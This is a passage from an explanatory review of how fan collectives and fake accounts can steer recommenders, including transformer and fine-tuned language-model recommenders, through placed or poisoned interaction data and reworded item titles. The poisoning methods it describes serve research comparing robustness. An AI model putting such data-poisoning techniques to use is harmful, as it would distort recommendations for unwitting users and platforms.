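Sixty playlists are 0.006% of the data, so an amplification of 25 means the model recommended the song for about 0.15% of the test playlists, or 15 out of 10,000. It recommends an average song with 60 occurrences one fortieth as often, for less than one playlist in 10,000. The factor of 40 is large partly because the model almost never recommends such songs. Fifteen listeners instead of none could matter to a new artist, but almost no one else would notice the change.

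The next table shows the fraction of test playlists for which the model recommended the song, which is amplification multiplied by participation share. It compares members who chose the song's position based on the surrounding songs with members who inserted it at random.

| Playlists in the collective | Amplification, chosen position | Test playlists reached | Amplification, random position | Test playlists reached |
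|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 200 (0.02%) | 22.8 | 0.46% | 0 | 0% |
| about 1,000 (0.1%) | 16.4 | 1.6% | 3.4 | 0.34% |
| about 2,000 (0.2%) | 10.7 | 2.1% | 4.3 | 0.86% |

With chosen positions, amplification halves as the collective grows tenfold, although the song reaches nearly five times as many playlists, so the response curve rises early and then flattens. With random positions, 200 members have no effect and 1,000 have some, which looks more like a threshold. The same transformer can produce either shape, depending on where members put the song. With random positions, amplification also varied widely between training runs, and for 1,000 members its standard deviation was 4.5, larger than its average.

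For larger groups, a second way of choosing positions worked better. When the group had 2% of the playlists, this method reached an amplification of about 10, so the model recommended the song for about a fifth of the test playlists. A song that naturally occurs in 2% of playlists has an amplification of about 1.8 and is recommended for fewer than 4% of the test playlists.

### Why position matters

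During training, the model learns which songs tend to follow which contexts, where a context is the part of a playlist before a given point. Suppose it recommends ten songs in each context, and in 50 similar contexts the tenth-ranked song has 20 training examples. If 100 fans each add their song once, spread evenly over all 50 contexts, each context gains two examples and the song appears on no list. If they concentrate on four contexts, each gains 25 examples and the song enters all four lists. They could also look for contexts with so few other examples that two are enough. This last approach relies on the same principle as the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, in which a small collective succeeds if its signal has little competition.

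When every member put the target song in the same playlist position, whether first, second, fourth or sixth, the amplification was zero at all three sizes in the table. The fourth song can follow jazz in one playlist and heavy metal in another, so the target's context still differed between members.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also compared placing the target song at chosen and random positions in the same playlists. In this model, a playlist's order affects how the songs' vectors are combined but not the vectors themselves, so any difference had to come from the part of the transformer that processes the order. Chosen positions usually brought the target into the top 50 for the contexts that members had aimed at, while random positions generally did not.

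EASE and ordinary matrix factorization ignore the order of items in a playlist. A playlist produces the same row of data whether fans put the target in a chosen position or a random one, so careful placement wouldn't help them steer these linear models. Fans can use placement to steer the transformer.

However, a simple recommender can also use order. For example, it could count which songs follow which and recommend the ten that most often come next. This method has no neural network, but it would respond to the 100 fans exactly as in the example above. An experiment to measure the effect of complexity would therefore need to compare the transformer with a simple method like this one as well as with EASE.

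Choosing positions well also requires information that fans may not have, such as how popular each song is in the training data. When the researchers replaced the true figures with public stream counts from 2024, many years newer than the playlists, a collective with 1% of the data kept over 85% of its amplification, and one with 0.1% kept about half.

The researchers also drew their members at random from all playlists. Real fans' playlists would cover fewer kinds of context, so fans might find it easier to concentrate their effort.

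### One architecture with different settings

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner argue that their approach should work on any flexible, well-trained model, whatever the details of its architecture. In their appendices, they report further experiments on the same transformer, changing four settings and the length of training, but they do not compare architectures.

The settings were the learning rate, the number of attention heads (the parallel parts of the model that weigh earlier songs), the share of the network that training switches off at random, and the penalty on large weights. For a collective with 0.1% of the playlists, amplification was 16 with the original settings and 28 when the researchers changed all four, which included halving the number of heads. More than tripling the penalty alone raised amplification to 26. In the earlier linear examples, a stronger penalty reduced each member's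 effect on the weights, so a change that weakens a collective's influence on a linear recommender may not weaken it on a transformer. Each amplification figure is an average of five runs, which varied considerably.

The length of training mattered more than any of these settings.

| Passes over the data | Amplification, chosen position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 19 |
| 12 | 26 |
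| 18 | 16 |

The collective had almost no influence after one training pass but a great deal after 12, much as in the résumé experiment. Comparing a briefly trained language model with a fully trained linear one could therefore make the language model look harder to steer, largely because of its short training rather than its design.

### What happened to other songs

The total number of recommendations stayed the same, so each one the target gained was lost by another song. With a collective of 1%, the losses fell on songs of all levels of popularity, and no other song's total changed nearly as much as the target's. Members had used 157 popular songs as reference points when choosing positions. The model had recommended each of those songs an average of 361 times, and that average rose by about 3, which is within the margin of error. The other 2.2 million songs averaged 0.29 recommendations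 each, with no measurable change.

The campaign also reduced accuracy only slightly. Even for collectives with more than 3% of playlists, the loss was equivalent to the target song replacing a song the listener wanted in less than 15% of the cases where the model recommended the target.

In the contexts that members had aimed at, about 80% of the top 50 songs stayed the same after the model was retrained on the altered playlists, almost regardless of where members had put the target song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner think the other 20% mostly reflects the instability that Oh and colleagues measured, in which retraining reshuffles lists after almost any change. On that reading, around ten of the 50 songs change for reasons unrelated to the members' goal, and the campaign itself adds one song.

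### A language model that recommends books

Fedorova and colleagues tested a collective on a language-model recommender. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on data from 85,238 users of the book site Goodreads. Each prompt listed up to 25 of a user's interactions with young-adult books from before 2015, followed by the titles and authors of four books from 2015. The user had put two of the four on their shelf, and the model had to name those two.

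The collective tried to promote ten books by ten little-read authors. Its members were a random 80% of the training users who had shelved at least one of the 30 most popular books and none of the ten targets. Each member replaced the less popular of their two shelved 2015 books with one of the targets and added older books by one, three or seven of the target authors to their history. The researchers trained one model on each version of the altered data and one on the original data.

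They then took test users who had actually shelved a target book and offered each one that book, the other book the user had shelved, and two books by widely read authors. The table shows how many of these users each model recommended the target to.

| Target author | Interested test users | Original data | Older books by one author | By three authors | By seven authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
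| K.A. Holt | 26 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Allan Stratton | 21 | 2 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Julie Mayhew | 18 | 6 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Matthew Crow | 15 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Gabriella Lepore | 10 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| All ten authors | 149 | 47 | 145 | 145 | 142 |

Picking two of the four books at random would have included the target half the time, but the original model recommended it in only 32% of cases, so it was favouring the well-known books even for readers who preferred something else. After the collective acted, the model recommended the target in at least 95% of cases. The improvement was just as large when the rival books came from the 30 most widely read authors. In that test, the total rose from 31 to 143 when members added older books by one author.

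### What the book experiment leaves open

Each author has only 10 to 26 test users, so one user can change an author's result by up to ten percentage points. The overall improvement is far too large to be due to chance, but the samples are too small to compare authors reliably.

The collective was also very large, although Fedorova and colleagues do not give its size as a share of all users. If half of the training users were mainstream readers, the collective would have had about 34,000 members, or 40% of all users, and each target book would have gained about 3,400 readers in the data. Judging by the test set, each target originally had about 40 to 100 readers among the training users.

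A change of that size would probably steer a very simple recommender too. For example, if a popularity ranking always picked the two most-shelved of the four books, a target that rose from 50 readers to 3,450 would outrank every rival with fewer readers. The researchers didn't train a linear model or popularity ranking on the same altered data, so the result can't show that the language model was especially easy to steer.

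Adding older books by three or seven authors instead of one made almost no difference, probably because 145 successes out of 149 left little room for improvement. Another possible reason is that the older books contributed little, because in all three versions members had swapped one of their shelved books for a target. That swap changes the answer the model learns to give, much as the résumé collectives did by changing their job labels. An experiment with much smaller groups could show at what size the effect begins. The researchers expect smaller groups to succeed, given how large the improvement was, but did not test them because of the cost of retraining.

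The test also did not measure how often the model recommended the targets to people who had no interest in them. A model that named a target whenever it was shown one would have scored 149 out of 149. Such a model would be good for the books' authors but bad for many readers, whereas the collective's stated aim was to help the readers who like these books.

The reported loss in accuracy is at most 0.2 percentage points, but this measure counts a recommendation as successful if at least one of the two books is right, which random guessing would achieve five times out of six. The model got both books right for 66.9% of test users before the collective acted and for 64.0% to 65.1% afterwards, a net loss of about 380 to 620 users out of 21,310. Some of them may have received a target book they did not want. The swapped books may also have made the training data less informative, and part of the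 difference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

### Small numbers of fake accounts

In other recent experiments on language-model recommenders, a much smaller share of users took part, but they were fake accounts instead of fans. Some of the attackers also rewrote the descriptions of the items they promoted, so fans would probably have less effect.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, studied a recommender that generates semantic IDs with the same Qwen model as in the book experiment. Fake histories made up 1% of the data. When these histories put the target after random items, the share of top-ten lists containing it rose by at most about one percentage point. When they always put it after the same popular item, the share rose by 10 to 43 points, depending on the data set. As with the playlists, the effect depended on placing the target in a consistent context.

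The larger figures apply only to users whose latest choice was that popular item. If 2% of all users are in that position, a 40-point rise among them adds the target to the lists of 0.8% of all users. This resembles the résumé experiment, in which the researchers inserted the signal into every test résumé. But a popular item occurs naturally in many people's histories, so the effect can reach people who know nothing about the campaign.

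In several of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, doubling the share of fake data from 0.5% to 1% lowered the target's gain. Adding fake data to such a model may therefore reduce the effect as well as increase it.

The multimodal recommender in *VENOMREC* (2026), which combines text and images, responded to even fewer accounts. When the attacker controlled 0.05% of users, the target's exposure in top-five lists rose from zero to about 0.03, while accuracy hardly changed. Exposure kept rising, though not linearly, up to the largest share tested, 0.7%. This is one of the few response curves for a language-model recommender, but the attack also altered the item's content, so the curve does not isolate the effect of the accounts. *IndirectAD* increased its targets' exposure on four data sets and three other recommender models, with fake profiles making up as little as 0.05% of users.

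A language-model recommender can also be hard to steer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, tested one with three billion parameters. They added fake accounts equal to 2% of users and reworded the titles of five of the least popular items. On a set of beauty products, these items' top-ten hit ratio rose from about one in 10,000 to four in 10,000. On Goodreads data, it was zero both before and after the attack.

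The relative hit ratio for the beauty products is almost four, but the amplification is only about 0.015, because a 2% share gained the targets 0.03 percentage points.

### The same share with very different results

These experiments show that small groups can sometimes steer complex recommenders, especially when they tie their item to a particular context. They can't show that complexity is the reason. At 2% participation, the playlist collective reached about 20% of test playlists, while the attack by Zhao and colleagues gained 0.03 percentage points. That attack targeted a language model much larger than the playlist model, so ranking the systems by these figures would suggest that more complex models are harder to steer.

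That conclusion would be no better supported than the opposite one, because the two experiments differed in their items, data, actions and training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their model for two passes and adjusted only a small set of added weights, whereas the playlist model was trained in full for 18 passes. Even in the playlist model, the collective had almost no influence after one pass.

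Which of two similar models is easier to steer can depend on the attacker's method, even when the data are the same. Zhang and colleagues repeated one of their short-video experiments with a one-billion-parameter Llama model in place of Qwen. Their own method of building fake histories increased the target's presence in top-ten lists by about 4 points more with Qwen than with Llama. Each of the four simpler methods they tried increased it by about 2 to 3 points more with Llama. Testing only one method would therefore have given a misleadingly clear answer.

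The goal that developers set in training can matter as much as the choice of model. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained copies of the same fine-tuned language model, each with a different reward. They counted how many different products came first on the lists of 15,750 users. The starting model had 1,317. Rewarding it with the scores of a separately trained SASRec reduced the number to 837, with almost no change in accuracy. When the reward used only each product's average score across users, the number was 32, and accuracy fell by more than half. When it used only each score's difference from that average, the number was 1,830.

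The number of different products that rank first for users would affect a campaign, although Li and colleagues did not test one. If 32 products share the first-place rankings of 15,750 users, each ranks first for about 490 users on average, so a new product that displaced one of them could gain hundreds of users at once. With 1,830 products, the average is about nine users, and a campaign would be more likely to win users a few at a time. The response curve could therefore be abrupt for one model and gradual for the other, even though both have the same architecture and number of parameters.

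## Different recommenders given the same changes in data

An experiment on one recommender cannot show whether another's recommendations would have shifted less. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) came closer to a fair test by running the same coordinated campaign against several recommenders in a simulation.

Each run has 200 simulated users, 30 steps and 1,000 items, 40 of which are targets. At each step, the coordinated accounts interact with the targets, the recommender updates, and every ordinary user gets a list of ten items. The simulated users then click on, like, comment on or share some of what they see, and the recommender uses these reactions at the next step. The starting histories come from real data on news, films and music.

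Li and colleagues mainly measure how much a campaign raises the share of ordinary users' recommendation slots that targets fill. They compare each run with one that has the same users, items, recommender and random seed but no campaign. If targets fill 4% of slots without the campaign and 14% with it, the rise is 0.10. The table shows the average rise over ten seeds for a campaign of 1,120 interactions.

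| Recommender | News (MIND) | Films (MovieLens) | Music (LastFM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Popularity ranking | 0.026 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| Weighted sum | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.394 |
| Matrix factorization (MF) | Low | Low | 0.259 |
| BPR-MF | Low | Low | 0.015 |

On the music data, popularity ranking shifted the most, although it is the simplest recommender apart from random choice. Targets filled nearly half of its recommendation slots.

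The simulation's feedback loop may help explain this. The campaign supplies about 37 interactions per step, spread over 40 targets. Suppose one target reaches the top ten of a popularity ranking, where nearly all 200 users see it, and 5% of them click. It gains about ten interactions in a single step from people outside the campaign, and these help keep it on the list.

The weighted-sum recommender adds up an item's match with the user's interests, its recent popularity, its freshness, feedback from other users and a bonus for quality. It is more complex than popularity ranking but still linear. It moved three times as far as popularity ranking on the news data and less far than popularity ranking on the music data. On the film data, the difference was within the margin of error. Li and colleagues suggest that the music data is more responsive because people return to the same artists, but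 they did not test this.

### Two similar models, very different results

MF and BPR-MF both rank items by the inner product of user and item vectors, but the rise on the music data was 17 times as large for MF as for BPR-MF. The number of parameters and the presence of non-linear layers cannot explain this difference, because both are the same in the two models.

They differ in what training rewards. BPR stands for Bayesian personalized ranking. For a user who has chosen item *i* but not item *j*, it adjusts the vectors to increase

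ln σ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two items' scores, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The strength of each adjustment is proportional to 1 − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ). This is 0.5 when the scores are equal, but only about 0.05 when the chosen item is ahead by 3. Once the target is well ahead in a member's own ranking, that member's data therefore have little further effect. Meanwhile, every ordinary user who has not chosen the target counts as evidence against it whenever training picks it as item *j*.

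A matrix factorization model that learns only from observed interactions, as the original rating models do, gets no such evidence. Li and colleagues also attribute the difference to how the two objectives weight observed and unobserved interactions, though they did not isolate the cause. They describe the rise as low for both models on the news and film data, so the large difference on the music data may not hold elsewhere.

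Rules applied after scoring can also change the outcome. Li and colleagues lowered the scores of items whose interactions arrived in synchronized bursts. This reduced the targets' exposure with both popularity ranking and the weighted sum on all three data sets, but the simulation assumed that the platform could detect synchronization without error. Making the lists more varied often had no effect or helped the targets.

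The simulated population is also very small. When the number of users grew from 200 to 1,000 and the campaign stayed the same size, the rise on the music data shrank for both popularity ranking and the weighted sum. A campaign on a platform with millions of users would have to be far larger to produce similar figures.

### A sharp response without non-linear layers

Li and colleagues also tested the graph model LightGCN, first without the feedback loop. They added fake profiles, each linking one obscure film to 20 popular ones, to a small MovieLens data set and retrained the model. The table shows averages over five seeds.

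| Fake profiles | Places the target gained in the ranking | Users with the target in their top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 1,253 | 0% |
| 10% | 1,375 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 1,418 | 97% |

With 5% fake profiles, the target had already gained 1,253 of the eventual 1,418 places in the ranking, but nobody saw it in their recommendations. Doubling the share from 10% to 20% moved it up by only another 43 places on average, but that took it past the cutoff for almost everyone, which is why the last column appears to show a threshold between 10% and 20%.

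Accuracy hardly changed. The model's top 20 included about 7% of users' held-out films with or without fake profiles in the data, so a platform monitoring only this figure would have missed the campaign.

A second test, on the larger MovieLens-1M data set, included the feedback loop. It used nine target films (three obscure, three moderately popular and three popular), with five seeds each. The targets' share of slots did not rise with up to 15% fake profiles. At 20%, the average rise was at most 0.002 in each group. At 25%, it was about 0.035 in all three groups, and the share rose in all 45 combinations of film and seed. At 30%, the rise was about 0.033.

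If each list held ten films, as in the main experiments, a film on every list would fill 10% of the slots, so a rise of 0.035 would put the target film on about a third of the lists, averaged over the run. The film's initial popularity made almost no difference. Li and colleagues warn that the transition near 25% applies only to this set-up, with one kind of fake profile and one retraining schedule.

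These responses are sharp, although LightGCN has no non-linear layers. The earlier formula for one user's weight in another's vector shows what its linear averaging of vectors does as the campaign grows. Suppose an ordinary user has watched 100 films, including five of the 20 popular ones, and each of those five has 2,000 other viewers. If *m* fake profiles contain 21 films each, their combined weight in this user's vector after two steps is

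m / (√100 × √21) × 5 / (2,000 + m).

The weight is 0.014 with 302 fake profiles (5% of MovieLens-1M's 6,040 users) and 0.047 with 1,510 (25%). Five times as many profiles have only 3.3 times the weight, because they also add users to the popular films. The averaging step therefore makes the response more gradual.

The jump must come from elsewhere. One source is the list's cutoff, as in the linear example with a popular film and a target. Another could be training with the BPR objective, because it has to learn both the user vectors and the item vectors, as in matrix factorization.

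The formula also fits the finding that fake profiles containing only the target had almost no effect at any share. Such a profile has no items in common with a user who has not watched the target, so its weight in that user's vector after two steps is zero.

The shares of users in these tests are far larger than in most fan campaigns. In the version of MovieLens-1M used in *IndirectAD*, a 25% share would give a film about 1,510 more viewers, while the average film has about 233. The researchers also did not repeat the test with BPR-MF, which is this model without the averaging step, or with a non-linear graph model. The results show that a linear graph model can respond sharply, but not whether another model would have responded at a lower share.

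### Linear and non-linear versions side by side

Shilling research offers more comparisons. Researchers have studied the robustness of different algorithms since at least 2007, when Mobasher and colleagues published an analysis of attacks on recommenders. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presented a shared software library for testing attacks and defences.

Many newer attacks adapt to the recommender they target, which makes them unsuitable for comparing models. But three recent studies include results for a simple model and a more complex one given the same kind of fake profiles. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) compares matrix factorization with neural versions, and LightGCN with NGCF, the non-linear graph model that He and colleagues simplified to make LightGCN. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent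 Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the same two graph models with 1% fake users. *IndirectAD* compares matrix factorization with autoencoders, a type of neural network, with 0.1% fake users.

The table shows the rise in the percentage of users with a target on their list. The three studies used lists of 10, 50 and 20 items respectively.

| Models | Data | List length | Without non-linear layers | With non-linear layers |
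|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization and a neural version | MovieLens-100K | 10 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| | MovieLens-1M | 10 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | Amazon | 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| | MovieLens Tag Genome | 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| | Netflix | 10 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| LightGCN and NGCF | MovieLens-100K | 10 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| | MovieLens Tag Genome | 10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| | Douban Movie | 10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | MovieLens-100K | 50 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
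| | MovieLens-1M | 50 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| | Douban | 50 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Matrix factorization and Mult-VAE, an autoencoder | Amazon Books | 20 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| | Amazon Arts | 20 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| | Steam games | 20 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| | MovieLens-1M | 20 | 1.16 | 0.32 |

The non-linear model moved further in eight of the 15 comparisons, the simpler model moved further in five, and two were ties. Most of the differences are tiny. In the study with ten-item lists, each hit ratio has a margin of error of 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points, which is about as large as many of the gaps between models.

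LightGCN and NGCF are the most informative pair because they differ mainly in NGCF's non-linear steps and the learned transformations that go with them. Each moved further than the other in two of the six comparisons, and they tied in two. When Qiao and colleagues used a second kind of fake profile, NGCF moved nearly twice as far as LightGCN on MovieLens-100K and almost four times as far on Douban, but slightly less far on MovieLens-1M. Non-linearity may therefore matter for some campaigns, but it does not reliably make a graph model easier to steer.

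Changes to training sometimes mattered more. Qiao and colleagues included SimGCL, a graph model trained to ignore random noise added to its vectors. On Douban, the target's hit ratio rose by 1.09 percentage points in SimGCL and 0.21 in LightGCN. On MovieLens-100K, the rises were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.77 points. Among the five graph models, the hit ratio on MovieLens-1M moved most in LightCCF, which also has an additional training objective, but it hardly moved in that model on MovieLens-100K. In EGCF, another of the five, the same campaign on MovieLens-100K slightly lowered the target's hit ratio.

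### The choice of measure can reverse the order

The comparison between matrix factorization and its neural versions also depends on the measure. The neural version moved further in percentage points on four of the five data sets, but matrix factorization moved further on all five when measured by the relative hit ratio.

On the Tag Genome data, for example, the target's hit ratio rose from 0.02% to 0.12% with matrix factorization and from 0.05% to 0.20% with the neural version. The rise with matrix factorization was smaller in percentage points but larger in relative terms, at sixfold compared with fourfold. These multiples are imprecise because the starting values are so close to zero.

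The largest differences in the table come from *IndirectAD*, where matrix factorization was easier to steer. One reason may be that the attackers optimized their profiles on a matrix factorization model before testing them on the other recommenders. The samples are also small. On the Books data, the reported percentages fit 12 users out of 1,050 for matrix factorization and eight for the autoencoder. On MovieLens-1M, they fit gains of 11 users out of 952 for matrix factorization and three for the autoencoder. The attackers had only three fake accounts there, so a slightly different set of profiles might have changed the order.

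When the attackers halved their share to 0.05%, the order changed on the Books data, and the autoencoder moved slightly further, by 0.48 points compared with 0.38. On the Steam data, matrix factorization was slightly behind at 0.1% but far ahead at 0.05%, rising 0.83 points compared with 0.12. Which model moves further can therefore depend on the attackers' share, even with the same data and method.

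### Recommenders that also read reviews

None of the models in the previous table uses text. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two rating-based models with two neural networks that combine ratings and written reviews. Fake users, numbering 5% of the real users, gave each target the highest rating. The table below shows how many users then had a target in their top ten, for one simple kind of fake profile. Its second column gives the rate for random ranking, calculated from the size of each catalogue.

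| Amazon data | Random ranking | Matrix factorization | Neural matrix factorization | Reviews combined early | Reviews combined late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.28% | 10.0% | 4.1% | 0.41% | 0.40% |
| Car products | 0.32% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.24% | 0.21% |
| Pet supplies | 1.9% | 7.0% | 15.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% |

The two more complex models, which use text, showed the targets about as often as random ranking would, even though the attack was heavy. On the Books data, about 172 fake users had rated each target, while the average book had about 12 ratings.

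The comparison is not entirely fair, because models that read reviews need reviews to work with. For this simple attack, Gu and colleagues gave them random vectors that statistically resembled real reviews. These vectors may have carried no useful information about the target. When a language model wrote the reviews, the first text model's hit ratio on the Books data rose only from 0.41% to 0.46%.

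The researchers' own method has language-model agents choose items, rate them and write reviews that mention features of the target. On the Books data, it raised the hit ratios to 1.1% and 0.6% in the two text models, compared with 18.9% in matrix factorization and 5.5% in the neural version. The models with text remained much harder to steer, even when the attackers used text too. One possible reason is that their predictions rely heavily on real users' reviews, which fake accounts cannot change. But the models also differ in architecture, so text may not be the cause.

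Which of the two rating-based models was easier to steer depended on the campaign. For pet supplies, the simple profiles got the targets onto twice as many lists in the neural version of matrix factorization as in the ordinary version. A second kind of profile worked better on the ordinary version, reaching 11.6% of users, compared with 4.7% on the neural one.

A larger rise in predicted rating did not always lead to more recommendations. On the Books data, the simple profiles raised the targets' predicted rating by 0.87 in the neural model and 0.65 in matrix factorization, but matrix factorization put the targets on more than twice as many lists as the neural model did. Whether a target is recommended depends on how far it moves relative to competing items and how close it was to the cutoff.

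### The missing comparison

None of these studies includes both a linear recommender and one based on a language model. *CoSimRec* uses a language model in one test, but only to simulate how users react to recommendations. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues covers more than 200 studies of trustworthy recommendation with language models, but its discussion of robustness does not describe a comparison of these two types of recommender.

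The survey gives reasons to expect language models to respond differently. They rely more on item descriptions, so a seller can promote a product by adding a sentence that calls it the most popular choice among customers. A fan group that changes only its own playlists cannot edit those descriptions. The wider range of possible attacks therefore does not imply that language models respond more to clicks.

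Training on interactions may make language models easier to steer. Wang and colleagues report that language models used without further training tend to favour popular items less than traditional recommenders do, but that fine-tuning on recommendation data strengthens this preference. A campaign that makes a song more popular might therefore have little effect on a general-purpose language model and more on a fine-tuned one. A comparison with EASE or matrix factorization would need to include both versions.

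### How much one interaction can change

Oh and colleagues also deleted the same single interaction from several recommenders' data, which altered every user's list. They were not trying to promote anything. The next table gives their results for Foursquare, a data set with 2,106 users and 192,602 visits to places. A score of 1 means that no list changed. The "critical" interaction is the one that the most later interactions depend on.

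| Recommender | Random interaction deleted | Critical interaction deleted | Critical interaction's item replaced with the least popular one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TiSASRec | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| JODIE | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| LatentCross | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

All four are neural networks that use the order of events. LSTM is an older design that reads a history one item at a time. TiSASRec is a variant of SASRec that also uses the time between events. JODIE has linked networks for users and items, and LatentCross adds information such as time gaps to a network like LSTM.

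The older LSTM was the least stable under random deletion, but deleting the most damaging interaction instead hardly made it worse. Oh and colleagues point out that LSTM and TiSASRec use only each user's latest 50 interactions, which limits how far a change can spread. JODIE and LatentCross have no such limit. In LatentCross, deleting a random user's first interaction lowered the score to 0.86, compared with 0.96 for deleting a user's last one, because an early change affects more of the later training steps. The damage grew almost in proportion to the number of critical interactions deleted, from one to eight.

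The experiment therefore does not rank the models by complexity. EASE would be a useful addition because it is not trained in a series of steps that could magnify a single deletion, although items with nearly equal scores could still swap ranks.

Recommenders based on language models can be unstable even when the data stay the same. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, changing the order in which the prompt lists candidates can change which ones the model recommends, and some models favour those listed first. A stability test would have to keep that order fixed or average over many orders. Otherwise, a change caused by the prompt might look like the effect of deleting an interaction.

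### Why unstable lists may still be hard to steer

The score in these tests is rank-biased overlap, which compares two lists at every depth and gives the top places more weight:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (items shared by the two top-d lists) / d,

with the sum running over all depths *d* and *p* usually set to 0.9. Swapping the first two items changes only the comparison at depth 1, which has a weight of 0.1, so the score falls to 0.90. A result of 0.93 can therefore come from fairly small changes near the top of the lists.

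Suppose a campaign lifts a song from 1,000th place to tenth on every user's list and leaves the other songs in the same order. The campaign succeeds completely, raising the top-ten hit ratio from 0 to 100%. But the top nine songs stay the same, and from depth 10 to 999 the old and new lists differ by only one song, so their rank-biased overlap is about 0.98. By this measure, the campaign changed the lists less than a single random deletion did in any of the four recommenders in the table.

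The reverse can also happen. When Oh and colleagues replaced the item in one critical interaction with the least popular item, JODIE's and LatentCross's lists changed almost as much as if someone had shuffled them. This measure of change does not show whether the inserted item rose in the rankings. Instability could even hinder a fan group, because if each retraining reshuffles the lists for unrelated reasons, a song that barely makes the top ten one week may drop out the next.

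Sensitivity and steerability may still affect the same people. Oh and colleagues found that lists changed most for users whose preferences the model already predicted poorly. Gu and colleagues found that their fake accounts tended to get targets onto a larger share of lists for the least active fifth of users than for users overall. In both cases, the model may have had too little reliable information about these users to outweigh a change elsewhere in the data.

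Developers can make a trained recommender's lists more stable by training it further. *FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024) saves the recommender's original rankings as a reference, then randomly deletes, replaces or inserts a small fraction of interactions, such as 0.1%, in each pass of further training. A penalty discourages the model from changing the order of the top items in the reference lists. On three data sets, this made recommendations considerably more stable without reducing accuracy.

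Such training might weaken a small campaign that begins after the developer has saved the reference lists. But if the original model was trained on the campaign's data, the campaign's song would be in the reference lists too, and the extra training would help keep it there.

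## Coordinated behaviour on live platforms

The comparisons of different recommenders relied on stored data and simulated users or fake profiles. People on live platforms do try to influence what others see. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people in the United States in May 2025. Twenty had deliberately interacted with content to change other people's feeds, and 20 had avoided content for the same reason. Eight had done both, so 32 had done at least one.

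Of the 20 who had interacted, 16 wanted to promote people or groups they liked or supported. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a TikTok by a woman who was raising money and had asked viewers to help the video reach more feeds. Of the 20 who had avoided content, eight wanted to stop harmful material from spreading and seven gave political reasons. Avoidance is a weak signal for recommenders such as EASE, which can't tell a film someone avoided from one they had never heard of.

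The respondents came from a paid survey site and described their own behaviour, so the true share could be quite different. The questions were also about individual actions, so the answers don't show how many people had joined a campaign. For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American TikTok users and found some evidence of joint action. The users believed that TikTok suppressed content about marginalized groups and described individual and collective ways of resisting. The interviews explain why people act together but do not measure whether acting together works.

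### Campaigns that moved the charts

The clearest successes are on charts and trending lists. In March 2022, the Brazilian singer Anitta reached first place on Spotify's daily global chart with "Envolver". According to Reuters' *Pop star Anitta becomes first Brazilian to top Spotify's global charts* (2022), this followed an online campaign by Anitta and other Brazilian celebrities. The song had about 6.4 million plays that day. Guinness World Records, in *Anitta becomes first solo Latin artist to reach No. 1 on Spotify* (2022), reports that 4.1 million of them came from Brazil, where a number-one song averages 1.5 million plays a day.

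Brazilian listeners therefore supplied about 2.6 million more plays than is usual for a number-one song. Some of these plays may not have come from the campaign, because a dance challenge had also made the song popular. A chart is also a popularity ranking, and neither report gives figures for how many people Spotify's personalised recommender suggested the song to.

Organised fan groups routinely run such campaigns. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years observing 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs. The organisers form theories about how a platform ranks content, then tell much larger numbers of ordinary fans what to do. Their theories can be wrong, because they cannot see the platform's code or data.

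Platforms have changed their rules in response. The Chinese social network Weibo created a separate trending list for entertainment in December 2020, after fans had repeatedly pushed celebrities onto the main one. In 2023, the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to raise their idols' chart positions. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that this tactic generated $33.2 million in revenue in 2022. A rule like Melon's makes a tactic useless whether the ranking method is simple or complex.

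Campaigns on social feeds are harder to evaluate. In *Boosting popularity*, Zhao (2025) studied 900 comments that Chinese users wrote to make posts more visible, and 492 discussions of the practice. Zhao concludes that these comments keep posts in circulation for longer. But people probably choose to boost posts that already appeal to them, which might have spread anyway.

### Experiments on live feeds

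An experiment can separate a campaign's effect from a post's appeal. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023) describes one on r/worldnews, a Reddit news forum with over 14 million subscribers. When someone posted an article from a site that moderators considered unreliable, software randomly assigned the post to one of three groups. In the first, a message at the top of the discussion asked readers to check the facts and post links to evidence. In the second, the message also suggested voting against poor articles. The third group had no message.

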